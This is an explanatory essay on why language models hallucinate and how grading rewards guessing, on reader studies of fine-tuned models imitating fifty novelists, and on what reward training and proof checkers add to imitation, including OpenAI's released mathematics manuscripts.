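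The best-known consequence of the theorem is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as they write about them. The errors don't have to be on the birthdays that appeared once, since a model with a perfect memory would get all of those right. Those birthdays matter only as an estimate of how many others are missing from the text. Country capitals all appear many times, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

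The full statement includes a correction for chance. If s is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a million examples, the third term is almost 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most s plus a small correction, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

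### Two ways to avoid errors

A model that only repeated its training text would never write a falsehood if that text contained no errors. In the example, it would give each of the 80 known statements a probability of 1/80 and the other 20 people's birthdays a probability of zero. All of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of people's writing, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would guarantee nothing. But the model's loss would be infinite on the next obituary of one of those 20 people.

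A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would also avoid errors, but it would be an even worse predictor of text, because people seldom write that sentence.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to a base model's training text doesn't remove the errors, and Kalai and colleagues allowed for such examples in their proof. People write "I don't know" about things they don't know, so a model that imitates them learns to write it about the same things and about as often. It should instead write it about whatever is missing from its own training.

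These limits apply to base models. In post-training, developers no longer need the model to match the proportions in people's writing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

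### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training has greatly reduced hallucinations but hasn't eliminated them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the work, attributes their persistence to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Even a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little.

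One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

This kind of grading certainly rewards guessing, but how much of the remaining hallucination it causes is less certain, since a benchmark doesn't train a model. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, so models that guess are favored. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong the effect is.

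Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence c is greater than t, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 when t = 0.75, and 9 when t = 0.9. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, but not when the penalty is 3, because it would lose 0.6.

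Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model generates two answers and declines to give either if it judges them inconsistent. The first two columns of figures in the table give accuracy without and with this check. The other three give the average score when a wrong answer loses 1 point: first when the question doesn't mention the penalty, then when it does, and finally when it does and the model uses the check.

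| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when wrong answers were penalized, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The grading also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but judging from the figures it declined about a third of the questions, and it came second when wrong answers were penalized but the models weren't told. Telling the models about the penalty raised all four scores without further training, so they could adjust how often they guessed, but they didn't adjust enough. When a wrong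 answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues report that with stated rules the check helped even when wrong answers carried no penalty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in that condition they replaced the check by having the model pick the better of its two answers. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that does well when the penalty is stated may still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

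### What the theorem leaves out

The birthday result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so knowing everyone else's birthday doesn't help you work out Kalai's. Much of what people want to know does follow patterns. For example, someone who has learned to add can correctly write "4,817 + 2,266 = 7,083" without having seen it before.

Models also make errors that the single-appearance bound doesn't predict. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, and no rare fact is involved. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts one. Models have often invented references too, although few real books and articles should appear only once in the training text, since they are usually listed in many catalogues, personal web pages and bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues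 suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Part of the rise presumably comes from more lawyers using chatbots.

Search helps most with the facts the theorem covers, because a model that can find a birthday in an obituary doesn't need to have learned it. Search doesn't help if the birthday isn't published anywhere, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

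Giving up calibration doesn't by itself stop a model from hallucinating. A model that always guesses 1 January for the 20 people it doesn't know is as badly calibrated as the one that repeats its training text, and it still gets nearly all of the 20 wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that hallucination depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation. Using a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, they proved that a model that innovates very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating.

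The result depends on the strong assumptions that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. The second assumption fits birthdays but not sums, because a model can work out which unseen sums are correct. The framework also treats anything the source of the training text might contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that could never appear there.

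Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim more broadly that no computable model can be free of hallucinations. One proof lists all models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing showed no algorithm can answer in every case. These arguments show that no model can answer every question correctly, but few people would have expected one to. The halting proof also requires the model to answer yes or no every time, and a model that could reply "I don't know" would not have to state a falsehood.

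### Hallucination rates in 2026

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. Published rates vary partly because different benchmarks count different things.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a widely used test of knowledge whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. At first only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 out of a possible 100. The test also gives a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, so its 86% rate means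 that it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined to answer the remaining 6%.

By November the best figure was far lower. Voss gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an updated version of the test, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. If the rate is still defined the same way, a model with this rate that answered half the questions correctly would give wrong answers to only about 2% of all the questions. It would have learned to decline almost every question it couldn't answer, which the theorem doesn't rule out for post-trained models.

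Two models that know the same amount can hallucinate at different rates if one declines to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions of 38.8% of the things they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. But declining more often makes a model less useful, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

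Questions about things that don't exist directly test whether a model can recognise what it doesn't know, since "I don't know" is the only good answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models how much is known about each of 200 microbes with made-up names, and allowed them to answer "NA". In about a third of cases, the models gave a level of knowledge anyway. GPT-5-nano did so for 0.5% of the names, the full GPT-5 for 2.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B for 92%. Since GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5, recognising an unknown name doesn't seem to require the larger model's knowledge.

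Progress has been slower in programming, where models sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5% of the packages they named, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it named but had the lowest rate per response, mostly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

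Models make some errors even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reported on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Missing facts probably don't explain the other 7.6%, because a model that usually answers a simple sum correctly must already be able to work it out.

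## Prose in the style of fifty authors: does imitating good writing produce good writing?

A paragraph of fiction has no right answer to check it against, so researchers usually show readers a model's work beside a person's, without revealing which is which, and ask which is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Stephen King. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and the November 2026 version of the paper covers 544 readers.

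The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. Three writers imitated each author. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed summary of another passage, and had to write up to 450 words with that content in that style. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

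In addition to this in-context prompting, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the original passages, leaving the test passage out of the training data. For the median author, training the model and generating 100,000 words cost about $81.

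The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. Judges saw a human passage and a model's passage with the same content and chose the better written one. To compare style, they also saw the imitated author's own passage and chose the closer match. Three of the writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

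### The reversal

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The odds ratio here is the odds that readers chose the model's passage divided by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio above 1 means they favoured the model's passage.

When judging quality, trained readers strongly preferred their colleagues' writing to the prompted models' (odds ratio 0.13), but they preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to their colleagues' (odds ratio 1.87). General readers favoured the models in both cases, with odds ratios of 1.82 for the prompted models and 5.42 for the fine-tuned ones.

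These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, they choose the human one with probability 1 − p, so the ratio is

[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²,

which is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, which means that trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage about 58 times in 100. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' ratio of 8.16 for style as an eightfold preference, but it corresponds to 74 choices against 26, or slightly less than three to one. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage.

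| Model | Quality, trained readers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained readers | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Prompted Claude did much better with trained readers than the other two prompted models. Its 95% confidence interval on quality is 33% to 54%, which includes an even split. The interval for the fine-tuned models is 52% to 64%, so trained readers preferred them only modestly. That preference may be less certain than the interval suggests, because the calculation allows for differences between readers but the result rests on only 30 passages, one from each fine-tuned model. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in those passages before anyone judged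 them, while one of the human passages was left with "fantasizing" misspelled.

The models were also competing with other imitators, not with the authors they imitated. The researchers kept the original passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) acknowledge that MFA-trained writers may not be very good at mimicry. One of the writers told them that the task had felt partly like paid labour. The study therefore shows that readers often preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Han Kang to a graduate student's, not that the model writes as well as she does.

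### What fine-tuning changed

In one test passage, from Han Kang's *The White Book*, a young woman gives birth alone in early winter, and the baby dies. The prompted Claude model compared the night to "a blade of ice pressed against her spine" and the pain to continents being torn apart. In the fine-tuned model's version, the mother fills the biggest rice bowl with water, puts it on the gas burner and waits for it to boil.

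Trained readers said they rejected prompted passages because of overwrought metaphors and endings that spelled out what had just happened. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured one part of this, the share of a passage's words that belonged to clichés. Claude 4.1 Opus listed candidates, and two of the researchers kept only those they both considered clichés. Passages with more clichés tended to get higher scores from Pangram, a program that detects AI text (correlation 0.60). Detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

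Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted passages with high detector scores. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect, and the three features the researchers measured accounted for about 25% combined, so most of the effect must have come from something else.

The training objective suggests why closer imitation would help. Suppose writers in general follow "her heart" with "raced" half the time, but one novelist does so once in a hundred times. A model that imitates writers in general should give this cliché a probability of 0.5, while one that imitates the novelist should give it 0.01. In the chess experiment, favouring the most common move helped because most departures from it were blunders. In fiction, some departures from the most common wording make the writing good, and a model is more likely to reproduce them if it imitates the particular writers who make them.

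This is good evidence that imitation can produce good prose. The fine-tuning used only the authors' books and summaries of them, with no ratings from readers, and the prose improved because the model imitated a narrower range of writing more closely.

However, GPT-4o had already been through post-training, which Chakrabarty and colleagues blame for the safe, polite manner of its prompted prose. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by undoing that. One could test this by fine-tuning a model on one novelist and having it imitate another. If trained readers liked the result nearly as much, learning the particular voice would matter less than losing the chatbot's manner.

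Some of the test passages may also have been in GPT-4o's original training text, which probably included many of these novels. The researchers regenerated any output that repeated the original passage word for word. This rules out simple copying, but the model could still have retained useful information about the passage.

### Authors who were harder to imitate

When the researchers combined both groups of readers, the model won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors and on style for 29. The two exceptions on quality were Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee, for whom readers chose the model's passage 49% of the time. The model lost on style only for Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction mixes internet slang, crude jokes and sudden changes of tone. Readers chose the model's passage as the closer match to his style 18% of the time.

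In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon suggests that Tulathimutte's kind of humour is hard to reproduce without making it generic. This seems more plausible than Dhillon's other suggestion, that Tulathimutte, who had published only two books, has written too little for the model to learn from. The study found no relation between the amount of text by an author and how well the model did.

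The figures for individual authors are rough, because each rests on a single passage by the model and 72 judgements, 63 of them from general readers. The same Tulathimutte passage narrowly won on quality, and in one pairing all three trained readers preferred it to the human version. One of them praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", which suggests that a passage can have a strong voice without sounding like the author it imitates.

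### Two kinds of reader

Trained and general readers disagreed about the prompted models, so whether those models wrote well depends on whose preference counts. The two groups also differed in how far their own members agreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often readers of the same pair agreed and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The trained readers' values ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 and the general readers' from 0.08 to 0.26. If each side wins half the time, two trained readers would agree on about 70% to 84% of pairs, and two general readers on 54% to 63%. The general readers' preference for AI was therefore a tendency across a large group whose members often disagreed about particular passages.

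Closer agreement among the trained readers does not prove that their judgement was better, because they came from similar programs, and people with similar training can make the same mistakes. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's homogenizing voice was no different from "the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs".

In explaining their judgments, general readers often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. One, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Trained readers wrote more, quoted more and discussed how a narrator's perspective or a particular image worked. But the question given to both groups may have encouraged the general readers' approach, because it listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria but not originality.

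An older study of poetry found a similar preference for easy reading. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked non-experts to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance, and were more likely to think a person had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT. In a second experiment, described in a press release from Nature Asia, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, and those who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the AI ones more highly. Porter and Machery suggest that readers understood the AI poems more easily because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

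The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He judged the poems, while Porter and Machery measured how readers responded to them. Both can be right, because people may prefer a banal poem they understand to a good one they don't.

Plato thought that an imitator would copy whatever looks beautiful to people who know nothing about the subject. This might explain why general readers liked the prompted prose, but the fine-tuning result is harder to explain this way, because the trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' work even though they had rejected the prompted prose.

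A larger sample of readers doesn't necessarily show whether the writing they prefer is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. This suggests that the preference extends beyond the participants in their own study, but people chose to take the quiz, and the overall figure doesn't separate experienced fiction readers from everyone else.

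A blind comparison has the advantage of keeping an author's reputation from affecting the choice, but it measures a quick reaction to a short passage without its context. A reader might choose the smoother of two pages and later find herself thinking about the rougher one. And because each choice is between two passages, the preferred one may still be bad.

### Writers who had chosen the machine

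The companion paper reports that trained readers preferred human writing to that of prompted models in 82.7% of comparisons, but preferred the writing of fine-tuned models to human writing in 62%. These figures differ from the ones above because they count the majority vote of three readers for each pair, which tends to magnify a preference the readers share. The paper used an earlier sample with 131 general readers.

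A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which passages AI had written. One writer, who often edited high-school essays and had thought they were good at spotting AI text, called the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening". Another began to doubt their grasp of language and wondered whether their writing would ever reach that level. A third admitted they had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

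The researchers' choice of examples probably made these reactions stronger. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, another judge had preferred the AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI passage to a colleague's. The writers therefore saw only pairs in which the AI passage had been preferred, although trained readers had usually chosen the human passage when the model was only prompted.

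The writers had learned that they couldn't reliably recognise AI prose, but their taste may still have been good. They had chosen the passage they thought was better written, without trying to guess who wrote it. If the fine-tuned model's passage really was better, choosing it showed good taste. Some writers responded that they came to value writing for what it does for the person writing. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking".

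### Who supplied the story

Han Kang had already decided what would happen in both the human and the AI versions of the birth scene. The summary included the scissors, the sewing box, the gown made from scraps of fabric and the cold floor. Choosing the words is a large part of writing fiction, but a novelist also has to decide what happens and what to leave out.

Models seem to have recognisable habits in narrative too. *StoryScope* (2026) trained classifiers to tell human stories from AI ones. A classifier that used 30 narrative features scored 84.8% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 85.8% for one that used features of style. Narrative features still worked after the researchers altered the style of the stories. So a story that a model wrote in a novelist's style might still be recognisable as AI-written from its narrative.

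A recognisable style isn't a fault in itself, and nobody thinks less of a novelist for having one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the lab behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the strongest models could also name many human authors from a single text. *Fabula* (2026) lists more direct criticisms from writers, who complain of clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings, though it adds that newer models seem to be improving.

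In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) left more of the story to the model. They took the first halves of 25 Japanese stories and gave each one four endings. One was the author's own, one came from ChatGPT-4 with simple instructions, one came from ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions, and one was a ChatGPT-4 ending that the author had edited. Fifty-eight readers with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings without knowing which was which.

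The edited endings ranked highest for quality, followed by the authors' own, and the endings from simple instructions ranked last. The differences were small, and the clearest was between the edited endings and those from simple instructions. But the edited endings ranked lowest for originality. A study that compared endings only on quality would have missed this, as the fifty-author study may have done. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is better evidence that a text can rank high for quality but low for originality than of what current models can do.

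The models in the fifty-author study also imitated existing styles. People learn to write this way too, so the exercise isn't trivial. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention the novelist Benjamin Nugent, who spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. But fine-tuning needs existing work to imitate, so the study can't show whether a model could develop a style that no author already had.

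Length is a separate problem because the characters have to stay consistent and the plot has to develop, so a model that writes a convincing page may not write a convincing second chapter. Dhillon expects models to sustain an imitated voice over longer works before they can write a strong novel without guidance. For now, he thinks the most realistic method is for a person to edit and redirect the model after each scene.

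*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes early findings from a study of complete AI-generated novels. The same model produced markedly different fiction depending on how the researchers accessed it, prompted it and organised the work. A disappointing novel from a chatbot may therefore be weak evidence of what the same model could produce with a better method, and much of the quality of a good one might come from the person directing the model.

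## Proof checkers, raters and machine judges: what rewards add to imitation

Fine-tuning on one novelist's books improved a model's prose by giving it better text to imitate. Training with rewards instead scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more probable. Those answers may be ones nobody has written before, so rewards could in principle take a model beyond imitation. The direction depends on whether the scores come from a program that checks the answers, people who rate them, or another model.

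### Learning from a checker

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with verifiable rewards. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, it returns 1 if the model's code passes a set of tests. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward.

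A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If an attempt earns the reward r, and the group has the average reward r̄ and the standard deviation σ, the attempt's *advantage* is

A = (r − r̄)/σ.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean reward r̄ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on how often people write an answer, so a popular misconception gets no reward even if it would lower the loss in next-token prediction.

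If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero) and the model learns nothing from the problem. The checker can reward a correct solution only after the model has produced one, which raises the question of whether this training can teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

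Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has the probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at only 1%, this reaches 92% after 256 attempts.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

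Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 15.5% with one attempt and about 96% with 256. If training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, those averages become 45% and 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training mostly makes models more reliable at finding solutions that the base model could already produce. In their experiments, a small model did learn to solve new problems through imitation, when it was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result about rewards, using 29 school-level problems that a small model had failed before reward training and solved after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64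 tries at each.

One reply is that more attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too, and reports that by this measure training helps at every number of attempts. This is a fair criticism of pass@k, but lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to the hardest questions in one set, and for 24 of 25 questions they found at least one answer with correct reasoning. They found the same pattern with programming problems, where a guess would rarely pass all the tests.

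Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) offer a better counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language so that no model could have read the solutions. On one family of 100 test puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle. Ordinary reward training failed too, because there was no success to reinforce. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%.

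A model that fails 12,800 times in a row doesn't have the ability in any useful sense, even if it might have solved the puzzle in a million tries. But the result depends on rewarding partial progress, which is easier for programs, because they can pass tests one at a time, than for proofs, because a proof with a gap may be worthless or nearly complete.

Adding a little imitation is another way around the zero-reward problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then used ordinary rewards. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas rewards alone lowered it by half a point.

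### Four per cent of the words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, identified where in a model's answers reward training makes a difference. They ran a small base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. The base model wrote the answers, but where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

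The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", so another test forced the base model to begin that way and then let it continue without intervention. A further test kept this opening but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models' choices differed.

| Method | Solved on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
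| The same opening, with the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The single word "Alright" accounts for about a third of the improvement. Since the word is unlikely to give the base model any mathematical knowledge, it probably makes the model continue like someone working carefully through a problem, much as a textbook heading made the Great Wall predictor more truthful.

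The later choices mattered more, and the researchers couldn't reproduce their effect by favouring whatever was already likely under the base model. Sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which resembles lowering the temperature, helped on easier problems but not on AIME. So the training did more than low temperature did for the chess models, although it changed few words. The mixture of the two models also kept more of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model.

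All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most used short training runs. Under these conditions, rewards mainly make rare successes common, and with the right help they can also produce successes that almost never occurred before.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader case for rewards in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that human data can make a system competent at many things but can't take it beyond what people already know. A system trained to reproduce human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem with Newton's mechanics, and one trained on much older reasoning might have appealed to spirits. People moved past these ideas by making predictions, doing experiments and seeing what happened. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn the same way, by acting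 over long periods and receiving rewards that depend on the results.

Silver and Sutton's objection applies to human ratings as well as to human text. If an expert scores a plan by reading it, the system can't learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked better. They call this human prejudgement. They don't object to rewards from people who have experienced the consequences, such as somebody who rates a cake after eating it rather than after only reading the recipe.

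Games are the clearest example of what rewards add to imitation. The transformers that imitated human chess players stopped improving at a rating of about 1500, but DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games against itself, beat the best chess program of its time. In mathematics, Silver and Sutton point to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

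Using a proof checker is an odd kind of experience, since it doesn't involve touching or observing anything. But the checker's verdict doesn't depend on what anyone expected, and that is the feature of experience that matters for the argument. Most other subjects have no such checker, and a system that had to learn medicine from consequences would have to treat patients. The argument is strongest where trials are easy to run and failures are harmless.

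### The 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a new internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the model on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

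The model can't have copied these solutions, because nobody had written them. Even if rewards only bring out what a base model could occasionally write, as Yue and colleagues' finding suggests, that may include proofs no mathematician has found. A proof that turns up once in ten thousand attempts is useless to someone who has to read them all, but a checker can pick it out. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the model's training, so we can't tell how much of the result came from imitation, rewards or the hours of computing.

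Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and that the other two relied on the same construction. A model trained only to write text that reads like a proof would not learn to avoid such an error, because a proof with a wrong sign still reads like a proof. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, would have rejected the step. About 45% of the released manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not.

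Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, explains on his blog what a successful check does establish. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and would reject only an attempt to prove it. The opposite mistake, stating a theorem slightly wrongly in a way that makes it true and easy to prove, is more dangerous because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

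A person therefore has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper, which can be hard. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry, but the meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the Xena post counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. According to the post, people hadn't yet finished all the checks, but there is no reason to expect the remaining ones to fail.

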